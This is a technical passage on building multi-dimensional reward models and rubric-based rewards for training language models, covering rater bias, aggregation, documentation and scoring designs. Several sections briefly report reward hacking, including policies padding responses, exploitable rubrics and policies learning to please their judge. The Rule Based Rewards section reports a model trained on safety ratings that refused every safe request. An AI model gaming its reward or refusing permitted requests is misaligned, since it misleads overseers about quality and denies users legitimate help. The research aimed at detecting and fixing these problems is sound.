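Models have their own biases and may favour a response because it is long, has a certain style or appears in a certain position. Wang and colleagues cite position biases of 25 to 75 percent for GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, compared with a gap of about 5 percentage points for their own human raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to imitate it. The paper adds that a dataset inherits its rater's mistakes, and that OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of GPT-4's ratings. The bias figures come from old models, so developers should test the model they plan to use.

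Recent projects have used both models and people as raters. The RewardAnything researchers combined ratings from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google models. This should reduce the effect of any one model's preference for its own work, but not of biases the models share. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (Saha, Halder and colleagues, 2026) replaced human labels with automated safety and helpfulness scorers. This improved the safety of small models using as little as one-eleventh of the data in a human-labelled alternative. The helpfulness scorer came from the UltraFeedback project, so some of GPT-4's 2023 preferences may have influenced models trained in 2026.

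Wang and colleagues, by contrast, used more than 6,400 human raters for HelpSteer3-Preference. They required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for software questions, and banned the raters from using language models. They note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to rate data, despite having the strongest models.

If a model does most of the rating, people should still rate a random sample on every dimension. The developer can also swap the order of the responses and see how often the scores change.

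### Error or a difference in values?

HelpSteer2 treats large disagreements mainly as noise to be filtered out. Xu and colleagues argue that much disagreement is legitimate because it comes from ambiguous tasks or different views, rather than from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. They cite an analysis of HelpSteer2 and another dataset, MultiPref, that found disagreement in more than 30 percent of examples and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure error.

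Suppose three people rate the safety of response C in the wasp example, which recommended a shop-bought foam, and give it 4, 4 and 1. The average is 3, the same as if all three had given it 3. The third rater may have missed the advice to spray from a distance, in which case a developer should discard the 1. They may be more cautious than the others about anyone going near a nest, in which case the developer should keep the 1 as a real difference. Or they may know that the foam is flammable, in which case the other two ratings are wrong and the developer should correct them. A developer can't tell from the average which case applies, and dropping the outlier would remove the most important rating if the foam is dangerous.

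Three ratings are rarely enough to show why raters disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, points out that a two-to-one split could occur because one rater has a different threshold for what counts as offensive or because one misread the post. A rater may also have no real preference, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues. HelpSteer2-Preference offered no "equally good" option because the researchers wanted raters to look harder for differences, but this may also have forced some arbitrary choices.

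The choice of raters also matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowdworkers with experts on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons of responses from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual comparisons but ranked the six models in the same order. Their disagreement is therefore a bigger concern for training a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons, than for choosing between a few models. The agreement on rankings may not hold for more models. The paper estimated that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models with probability 0.86.

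*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that there is no value-neutral way to combine differing preferences. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style would be badly served on all three dimensions. This argument against averaging is strong for matters of taste but weaker for ratings of correctness, where a developer can check the facts. The developer of a model with a single default behaviour must still choose what that behaviour will be. Xu and colleagues suggest learning from courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

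Disagreements between raters are easier to interpret when the raters give reasons. The raters for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each choice in one or two sentences. Such justifications can reveal a misunderstanding or a fault that other raters missed. When raters seem to genuinely disagree, the developer can keep the spread of their ratings as well as the average. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) presents a way to train reward models on that spread.

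### What the documentation should report

These decisions can affect the finished model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that the mix of raters, the rating scale and the handling of disagreement can all change how a trained model behaves. Yet developers of major models have said almost nothing about their raters since 2022, according to Xu and colleagues. Good documentation should include:

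- Who the raters were, how the developer recruited and trained them, and which contractor managed each part of the data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one contractor's raters gave stronger preferences than another's, although differences in the prompts may also explain this.
- The full instructions, with examples and any changes made during collection.
- The sources of the prompts and responses, including the models that wrote the responses.
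- The number of raters per response and the rule for adding more.
- Agreement on each dimension before filtering and after every filter, together with the average and spread of the scores.
- How many ratings the developer removed at each step, and why.
- Individual ratings, with an anonymous code for each rater. Nvidia first released only average scores for HelpSteer2 and added individual ratings later. *Whose Gold?* could not use the dataset to compare groups of raters, partly because it lacked rater identities.
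- For ratings by a language model, the exact version, the prompt, the order in which it saw the responses, and its agreement with people on each dimension.

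## Training a reward model that predicts several dimensions

Once developers have ratings, they can train a reward model to predict them for new responses. The simplest design replaces the final layer of a language model. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The final layer normally uses the hidden state to predict the next token. Its replacement is a linear layer that turns the hidden state into one predicted rating per dimension.

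### Regression on the ratings

Let f(x, y) be the hidden state at the last token of response y to prompt x. Each dimension i has its own list of weights wᵢ, and its predicted rating is the weighted sum wᵢ · f(x, y). If the raters gave the response rᵢ on that dimension, the loss for the response is

L = Σᵢ (wᵢ · f(x, y) − rᵢ)²

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but suppose the hidden state for response A in the wasp example is just (1, 2, −1). Raters gave A a 4 for helpfulness and a 1 for safety.

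| Dimension | Weights | Prediction | Rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | (1.5, 0.8, −0.3) | 3.4 | 4 | 0.36 |
| Safety | (0.5, 0.2, −0.6) | 1.5 | 1 | 0.25 |

The loss is 0.61. Training moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the helpfulness weights become (1.56, 0.92, −0.36) and the safety weights become (0.45, 0.10, −0.55). The predictions are now 3.76 and 1.2, and the loss falls to about 0.10. In practice, training repeats this over thousands of responses and usually adjusts the rest of the language model too.

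Squared error trains the model to predict the average rating for each response, so the model learns nothing about how much the raters disagreed. Dimensions with widely spread ratings also dominate training. In HelpSteer2, always predicting a dimension's average rating would give a squared error of about 1.6 for helpfulness but only 0.4 for coherence, so training can reduce the total error much more by improving the helpfulness predictions. Dividing each dimension's ratings by their spread would even this out, but it would also give more influence to the noise in coherence ratings.

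For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B this way, with five outputs. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each have a better and a worse response. A reward model is correct when it scores the better one higher. The model scored 88.8 percent, while the same language model trained on the first HelpSteer dataset scored 66.1 percent, so the quality of the ratings can matter a lot even when the design stays the same. A good result on RewardBench doesn't guarantee that a reward model will train a good policy.

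Bradley–Terry training does not fix the overall level of each prompt's scores, whereas regression fits the scores to the ratings. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that a regression score of 4 on one prompt means a better response than a score of 2 on another. This holds only if raters applied the scale consistently across prompts and the model predicts well on new ones.

### ArmoRM: many datasets and a gate

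Few datasets cover every dimension a developer wants. ArmoRM, which Wang and colleagues released in 2024, combines eight of them to predict 19 dimensions:

| Dataset | Rated responses | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
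| BeaverTails | 30,000 | Safe or unsafe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | One general score |
| Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| OpenOrca | 13,000 | One score from a judge |
| Math-Preference | 2,400 | Adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The researchers converted all the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, with "safe" counting as 1. They kept HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings separate from UltraFeedback's because HelpSteer's came from people and UltraFeedback's came from GPT-4, under different instructions. Most responses had ratings from only one dataset, so the loss skips any dimension without a rating.

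One method starts from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B, leaves it unchanged, and fits only a new linear layer that predicts the dimensions. Ordinary regression software can fit this layer without a GPU, so adding dimensions takes very little compute. But the layer can use only information that the hidden state already contains. If the original model never learned to represent honesty, the honesty scores will be poor.

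ArmoRM also produces a single overall score. A small neural network called a gate takes the hidden state at the end of the prompt as input and gives each dimension a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The researchers trained the gate on about a million pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, so it learned which dimensions best predict the preferred response for each kind of prompt. Since the ratings run from 0 to 1, two overall scores usually differ by only a fraction of a point, and the Bradley–Terry formula would give almost every choice a probability close to 50%. The loss therefore multiplies the scores by a factor that starts at 100 and changes during training.

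**The length penalty.** Most of the dimensions correlated strongly with verbosity. A gate with no negative weights cannot cancel this out, so the overall score would favour long responses. The researchers therefore subtracted some of the verbosity score v from each dimension's score before applying the gate:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢv

ArmoRM chose each λᵢ so that r′ᵢ had zero rank correlation with v. Rank correlation gives no simple formula for λᵢ, but ordinary correlation does. In that case, λᵢ is the correlation between the dimension and verbosity, multiplied by the dimension's standard deviation and divided by verbosity's. For example, if the correlation is 0.6 and the standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.15, λᵢ is 0.8.

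The correlation is zero on UltraFeedback, the dataset used to set the penalties, but it may return on other prompts or once a policy starts producing unusual responses. The penalty also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, nearly matching a model with 340 billion parameters. The Bradley–Terry model it was built on scored 83.6. ArmoRM did better than that model on difficult chat comparisons (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), but worse on easier chat (96.9 against 99.4). The comparison doesn't show how much the design helped, because ArmoRM was also trained on much more data, including 80,000 pairs from a dataset of mathematical reasoning. The study also did not test ArmoRM without the gate or the penalty. Other papers list ArmoRM at 90.8 because they leave out one of RewardBench's categories.

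### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model and a multi-dimensional one together, because combining separately trained models gave poor results (see the first section). One language model feeds two linear layers, one that outputs a single Bradley–Terry score and one that outputs a rating for each dimension. The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss on a set of comparisons plus the squared error on a set of ratings. The two sets need not share any prompts.

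They argue that training on each task improves the hidden state that the other uses. To predict correctness and verbosity separately, the model has to represent the difference between them, which makes it harder for a policy to raise the single score with padding alone. The comparisons train the model to tell better responses from worse ones, with far more examples than the ratings provide.

To support this, the paper proves that if the dimension ratings generally rise with overall preference, the average predicted rating is at least c times the single score minus a constant ε. A high single score therefore guarantees some minimum average rating. This is weak support in practice, because ε may be large and a response with a higher guaranteed minimum can still have a lower average rating.

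The experiments are more persuasive. The researchers trained small reward models, based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. They also trained the joint models on HelpSteer2's ratings. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model's single score favoured the better response. The prompts in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench differ from those in the training comparisons.

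| Test set | Bradley–Terry, 40,000 comparisons | Joint, 40,000 comparisons | Bradley–Terry, 400,000 comparisons | Joint, 400,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback | 68.8 | 72.9 | 72.1 | 76.0 |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 73.0 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

Joint training improved results on every benchmark, most of all on HHH-Alignment. However, a group of three Bradley–Terry models did better on MT-Bench with the larger training set, scoring 73.7.

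Zhang and colleagues also used the reward models to train a policy and to pick the best of up to 405 responses, on prompts from a different source than the training comparisons. A reference score from a larger reward model kept rising when they used the joint model. When they used the Bradley–Terry model alone, the policy's responses became more complex and wordier, while their helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. The joint model produced those five ratings, so the reference score is better evidence. The problem was less clear with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, so small reward models may benefit most from the joint approach.

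The dimension ratings improved too. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average of the predicted ratings scored 79.9 on RewardBench after joint training, compared with 66.0 after training on HelpSteer2's ratings alone. Some of that gain could come from the 40,000 extra comparisons. But in a smaller experiment, the researchers derived the comparisons from the ratings, so the joint model had no new data. It still gained 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and 6.3 on UltraFeedback, although neither model scored above 57 percent, and guessing would score 50.

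### Giving the model the name of the dimension

All the designs so far have a fixed list of outputs, and adding a dimension means collecting ratings and training again. The RLBFF reward model instead reads the dimension as part of its input. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B to answer "Yes" or "No" when given a prompt, a response and a principle such as "avoidance of repetition". The score is

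ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. A 50 percent chance of "Yes" scores 0, 90 percent scores 2.2 and 99 percent scores 4.6. A score above 0 therefore has the same meaning for every prompt: the model thinks the response probably satisfies the principle.

The researchers compared this model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and responses. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness. PrincipleBench, which the researchers built, has 487 pairs that three human raters all agreed differ on one of seven qualities, such as clarity or relevance.

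| Test | Bradley–Terry | RLBFF, principle chosen for each category | RLBFF, "accuracy of information" throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 78.5 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 70.9 |
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 | Not reported |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because the Bradley–Terry model receives no information about what each category tests. RLBFF is still ahead, but its lead on JudgeBench shrinks from 7.4 points to 2.0. Its largest lead, 80.5 to 64.2, is on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better response is short and the worse one is long and detailed. On the easy part, where the better response is the detailed one, the Bradley–Terry model scored higher, 89.2 to 85.5. Naming a principle seems to make the scorer much less dependent on length.

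The choice of wording can be hard to predict. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the researchers used the principle "ethical compliance", which has no obvious connection with logic. PrincipleBench also covers common qualities similar to many in the training data, so a developer who wants to score something unusual should first check the model against a few hundred human labels.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers. This raised the score to 86.2 on RM-Bench and 81.4 on JudgeBench, but it takes over 100 times as long. On PrincipleBench it scored 83.8, lower than every faster model tested. They suggest that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness and too little to qualities such as clarity.

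### Learning the dimensions from comparisons

A reward model can also find its own dimensions in ordinary comparisons. A mixture-of-experts reward model has several scoring layers, called experts, and a router that sets their weights from the prompt. The reward is

r(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) rₖ(x, y)

where πₖ(x) is the router's weight for expert k and rₖ(x, y) is that expert's score. ArmoRM has the same structure, but its experts learn from named ratings. Here, nobody tells the experts what to specialise in.

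With standard training, the experts hardly specialise. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, found that the router gave the experts almost equal weight on every prompt. They added three penalties to the loss. Two push the router to use few experts for each prompt and to use all the experts about equally overall, and the third pushes the experts to judge pairs differently from one another. They call the result a sparse mixture of experts.

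They tested it on Reddit questions in four categories, including cooking and fiction, without showing the model the categories. On average, 84.8 percent of the prompts routed most strongly to an expert belonged to that expert's main category, up from 60.8 percent without the penalties. The penalties lowered accuracy from 72.9 to 70.2 percent on these questions and from 84.8 to 83.8 percent on a larger dataset.

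In return, the model adapted much better to new preferences. The researchers kept the experts fixed and refitted only the router, using 50 comparisons that favoured a particular quality, such as humour or scientific rigour. Accuracy across seven such qualities rose by 25.8 points to 72.1 percent, compared with 9.6 points without the penalties. ArmoRM gained only 0.6 points, perhaps partly because none of its 19 dimensions covers humour or storytelling.

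Developers still have to work out what each expert does. The June paper did this by asking a language model to describe the prompts to which the router gave an expert the most weight. The descriptions were of topics, such as competitive mathematics problems. But as many of the same researchers pointed out in August, routing weights show which prompts an expert receives, not how it judges the responses. In Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Routing Weights*, they propose looking at each expert's contribution to the choice between two responses, A and B:

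Δcₖ = πₖ(x) [rₖ(x, A) − rₖ(x, B)]

Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.9 and scores two responses 2.0 and 1.9, while another has a weight of 0.1 and scores them 3 and 0. The first expert contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to the difference between the responses' total scores, and the second contributes 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A developer who looked only at the weights would miss that the second expert has much more influence on the choice.

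For each expert, the researchers took the ten pairs to which it contributed most and had a language model describe what the expert preferred. The descriptions cover the responses as well as the topic. One expert trained on Reddit data preferred "blunt, sardonic humor" to polite replies. Another, trained on a general dataset, preferred textbook-style exposition to direct answers.

The expert and the full model preferred the same response in 93 percent of the pairs chosen by contribution and 78 percent of those chosen by routing weight. But removing an expert changed the model's choice in only about 8 percent of the pairs chosen to represent that expert, so the other experts usually supported the same choice. In the general dataset, three of the 20 experts got the same description. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may not correspond to clean, meaningful dimensions.

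The same calculation is useful for ArmoRM. If the gate gives safety a weight of 0.6 but both responses are equally safe, safety does not affect which one is preferred.

### Choosing a design

None of these studies compares all the designs on the same data and language model, so the choice depends mainly on what labels a developer has and how often the dimensions will change.

| Design | Labels needed | To add a dimension | Main weakness |
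|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Ratings on every dimension | Collect ratings and refit | Weak if ratings are few or noisy |
| Regression with a gate | Ratings and comparisons | Collect ratings, then refit the layer and gate | Weights are harder to justify |
| Joint training | Some ratings and many comparisons | Collect ratings and retrain | Tested mostly on small models |
| Principle as input | Yes-or-no labels on many principles | Write its name | One run per dimension, and sensitive to wording |
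| Sparse experts | Comparisons only | Refit the router on new comparisons | Dimensions need interpreting and may not be the ones wanted |

Regression is the natural starting point for a fixed list of dimensions, such as the medical assistant's in the second section. The loss can skip "not applicable" entries, and pass-or-fail checks can count as 0 or 1. A quick test is to fit only the linear layer on top of an existing reward model and compare its error on new responses with the error from always predicting each dimension's average rating. If the layer does no better than the average on some dimension, the developer should train the whole model or get better ratings before relying on that score.

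If the developer also has tens of thousands of comparisons, joint training is probably worth the small extra effort, especially if they plan to train a policy against the score. A principle-based model makes more sense while the dimensions are still changing, or when customers want to define their own. It also lets the developer try out a dimension before paying anyone to rate it.

Sparse experts suit a product that adapts to individual tastes, but they are a poor choice for safety. Nothing in their training guarantees that any expert will learn to detect dangerous medical instructions, so this check needs its own labels and output.

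## Scoring with written criteria and a language model as judge

A developer can write the requirements as a rubric instead of training a reward model. A judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the score is the total weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the highest possible total. The developer can change what earns a high score by editing a sentence in the rubric.

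### The scoring formula

Let cⱼ be 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and let wⱼ be the criterion's points. If all the points are positive, the score is

Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

Many rubrics also have negative criteria, which describe mistakes and take points away. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, uses points from −10 to +10. Its formula counts only the positive points in the denominator and raises any negative result to 0:

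score = max(0, Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σ positive wⱼ)

If the denominator included the negative points, a perfect response would score above 1.

In an example from *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a clinician writes that a haemophilia patient's joint bleed won't stop and the patient's blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor. The medical assistant made by the researchers' company recommends fluids and more clotting factor but does not mention calling for help.

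| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The positive points add up to 25, so the result is (7 − 10) / 25 = −0.12, which becomes 0. If its last sentence had said to call for help, the same response would have scored 7/25 = 0.28. With that advice at the start, it would have scored 17/25 = 0.68.

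Raising negative results to 0 is reasonable for a benchmark but can discard useful information in training. A response that also forgot the fluids would score −10/25 = −0.4, which is also raised to 0, so both responses would get the same reward in GRPO even though one is better. A developer can avoid this by keeping the negative values during training.

### From safety rules to a rubric for each prompt

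In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) described an early system of this kind, which taught models when and how to refuse. They turned a simplified OpenAI safety policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology" and "criticises the user", and used rules to rank combinations of them. For a dangerous request, a brief, polite refusal ranked above a preachy one, which ranked above compliance.

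A judge estimated the probability that each statement was true of a response. The system multiplied the probabilities by weights and added the result to the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. To set the weights, the researchers generated four responses of known quality to each prompt and minimised this loss over pairs of them:

max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

R is the total reward, so the loss reaches zero once the better response leads by at least 1. There were only about 20 weights for each type of request, and fitting them took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled just 518 responses by hand, to refine the judge's instructions. They then compared three trained models:

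| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model was slightly less safe but avoided most of the unnecessary refusals. The test included only 70 prompts that called for refusal, and members of the research team did the rating.

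Rules were also easier to correct than ratings. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on human safety ratings refused every safe request in their evaluation, because too few of the comparisons showed a refusal as the worse response. They had to add examples and retrain the model. A rule against refusing safe requests penalises each such refusal directly. But the judge has to be able to apply the rules correctly. The largest judge tried was right about 94 percent of the time, and the smallest about 44 percent.

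Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, went further by giving every prompt its own rubric and using it as the whole reward. Language models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, guided by a reference answer to each. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric includes 5 points for applying the standard formula, which gives 780 units, and 5 for recommending only about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous.

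For training, they replaced these points with a fixed weight for each category of criterion: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

The best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, and up to 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than the same model trained on a judge's direct ratings from 1 to 10. Both figures are relative gains rather than percentage points. The GPQA-Diamond result is more independent of the training judge, because GPT-4o-mini filled that role and also graded the HealthBench responses, so the policy may have learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly. A fixed list of four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, did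 worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

A second experiment used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
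| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Comparing responses with a reference answer, without any rubric, raised the score by 7.8 points, and turning the reference into criteria added another 4.2. A rubric written without a reference answer was hardly better than the direct comparison.

### Marking one by one or all at once

Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of using a rubric. In one, the judge marked each criterion separately and a formula with fixed weights combined the marks. In the other, the judge read the whole list, with its importance labels, and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating generally produced the best results. They suggest that fixed weights can be brittle, but the comparison doesn't show whether the weights or the separate marking caused the difference.

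An overall rating also takes fewer judgements. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, it takes 16 judgements per prompt, while marking each criterion separately takes about 120. But an overall rating gives the developer only one number, and nobody can check how the judge combined the criteria to reach it. Separate marking is better for a developer who wants to track several dimensions or require a minimum score on one.

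The exact weights may matter less than the range of criteria. In another test, using only the essential criteria led to a score of 34.9 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for full rubrics. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8 percent.

### Where the criteria come from

HealthBench is the best-known source of expert criteria. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. Each criterion belongs to one of five dimensions: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. A developer can therefore apply the formula to each dimension separately.

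Most of the criteria apply to only one conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes 60,896 physician grades of responses against these 34. Developers should check a new judge against these grades, because changing the judge can change the scores a great deal. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that one alternative judge scored a model 27 points above OpenAI's published figure on the benchmark's hard subset.

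Experts can still assign weights inconsistently. *GAPS* (2025), which generates medical criteria from clinical guidelines, argues that HealthBench gives no clear reason why one criterion counts for more than another.

When a model writes the criteria instead, it can base them on a reference answer. The judge may also benefit from extra material. Bhattarai and colleagues showed their judge a source passage that the policy never saw, so the judge could check facts while the policy had to learn to answer without the passage.

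When there is no reference answer, a model can work out criteria by comparing good and bad responses. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues gave a model a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response and asked what distinguished them. In one example, the task was to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred response was "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one was "I did not hear from you". The model wrote a hard rule that the response must put the sentence in the negative, and a principle that it should otherwise keep the original meaning.

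Liu and colleagues used such rubrics to train two 8-billion-parameter models, one to write a rubric for any prompt and one to use it to choose between two responses. Together, the models averaged 70.1 percent across a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 57.7 percent for the same base model without the training.

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, which raised the average to 74.8. The method alternates between training the judge with the rubric writer fixed and training the writer with the judge fixed. Both earn a reward when the judge picks the response marked as preferred in the data. The writer receives only the prompt, so it can't simply describe the preferred response.

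### Filtering and repairing criteria

OpenRubrics keeps a rubric only if a model using it to choose between the two original responses picks the preferred one. This removes criteria that are irrelevant or favour the rejected response, but it can't remove a bias in the preferences themselves. If the raters favoured long responses, a criterion that rewards extra detail would pass.

A rubric can also rank two ordinary responses correctly and still be easy to exploit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a rubric for the capital of France that checks only for "Paris". A response that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system looks for such gaps before training:

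1. One model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge confirms that the defect is there and substantially lowers the quality.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch it.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the bad response now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds. The resulting rubrics favoured the better response in 77.1 percent of test pairs on average, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics that the same model wrote directly and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Policies trained on the resulting rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

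The same study tested the rubric-writing models from OpenRubrics and Rubric-ARM, which scored 68.0 and 68.5. The direct rubrics came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a newer general-purpose model not specially trained to write rubrics. The two trained models were at some disadvantage because the study didn't pair them with their own judges. Even so, a developer should try prompting a current model before training a specialised one.

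For high-stakes uses, experts should review the draft criteria. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical research benchmark, physicians independently mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", then resolve disagreements in writing before the rubric is final.

### Using code where possible

A program can check some criteria without a judge. In Lambert's museum example, a program can check whether the response lists exactly five artefacts, while a judge decides whether the descriptions contain irrelevant detail. The program uses less compute and gives the same answer every time.

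*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that splits scoring between programs and a language model judge. For each checkable criterion, a program extracts a value from the response and compares it with the correct one. The judge scores the other criteria, and the system combines all the results into one reward for GRPO. A single training run can include both prompts with only checkable criteria and prompts with a mixture. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

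### POW3R: shifting weight to what the policy can learn

A criterion's importance doesn't determine how much a policy can learn from it. In GRPO, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt has no effect, so the policy learns nothing from a criterion that all the responses meet or that none of them meets. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that about half of all criteria fell into one of these two groups for two untrained policies, and that important criteria were about as likely to do so as minor ones.

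The POW3R method measures how much the judge's marks on each criterion vary across the responses. It raises the weight of criteria with more variation than the average for their category and lowers the weight of those with less, within set limits. Each category keeps its share of the total reward.

For example, suppose accuracy and completeness each make up half the reward. Accuracy has two equally weighted criteria, the first met by every response and the second by half of them. Completeness has one criterion, which half the responses meet. At first, the second accuracy criterion is worth 0.25 of the reward and the completeness criterion 0.5. The marks on the two accuracy criteria have standard deviations of 0 and 0.5, which are 0 and 2 times their average. The adjustment multiplies each weight by a number halfway between 1 and its ratio, which gives 0.5 and 1.5. The second accuracy criterion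 is now worth 0.375 of the reward, so the policy has a stronger incentive to meet that criterion.

Tyagi and colleagues tested POW3R on medical conversations and on questions about images. It won 24 of 30 comparisons across models and measures, and reached the same level as ordinary rubric training in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) tested POW3R independently and found a modest gain of 0.9 points over ordinary GRPO. The paper's own method scored another 0.8 points higher than POW3R.

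POW3R could work poorly for rare but serious failures. If one response in 16 contains a dangerous instruction, scores on the criterion that checks for such instructions have a standard deviation of 0.24, about half that of a criterion that splits the responses evenly. POW3R would tend to reduce the weight of this criterion, even though it may matter most. A developer could exempt such criteria from the adjustment. Either way, evaluation should use the original weights, as it did in this study.

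### Checking a draft rubric

Even published rubrics contain faults that a careful reader can find.

One rubric in the paper by Ravichandran and colleagues combines two requirements, giving 5 points if the response answers the query and recommends professional advice. When a user demanded a definitive cause for a headache, the assistant declined to give a diagnosis, recommended seeing a professional, and got all 5 points. Two separate criteria would have forced a decision about whether declining counted as an answer.

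A response can meet some criteria just by mentioning a topic. For example, the haemophilia rubric gives 7 points to a response that "mentions fluid resuscitation", so a response that advised against fluids would also earn the points. "Recommends starting fluids" is a better criterion.

**Double counting.** In the same rubric, a response that never says to call for help misses 10 points and loses another 10. A failure this serious may deserve a 20-point difference, but the rubric's writer should choose that deliberately. Accidental double counting is more likely when two criteria describe the same thing in different words, such as "conveys urgency" and "says to go to hospital immediately".

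**The penalty for a known failure is too small.** The bicarbonate rubric takes off only 1 point for a response that recommends the full dose of 780 units without mentioning the risk. If that response also applies the formula, uses the patient's data and interprets the test result correctly, it earns 5 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 9 out of 22 on the rubric's original points. A response that just says to give about 150 units earns 5, so the dangerous response scores higher. A penalty of 10 points for recommending the full dose would reverse the order. Another solution is to group the criteria so that a response earns nothing for its working unless its dose is safe.

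Each criterion's sign is also worth checking. *Rubrics as Rewards* gives two sample criteria for common mistakes. One describes making a mistake and the other describes avoiding one, yet both carry −1 point. Read literally, the second penalises good responses. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing this type of criterion made no difference to the trained model's score. They suggest this is because models are bad at anticipating common mistakes, but the inconsistent wording may have contributed.

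Scoring a few deliberately bad responses by hand will expose most of these faults.

### When to use a rubric judge

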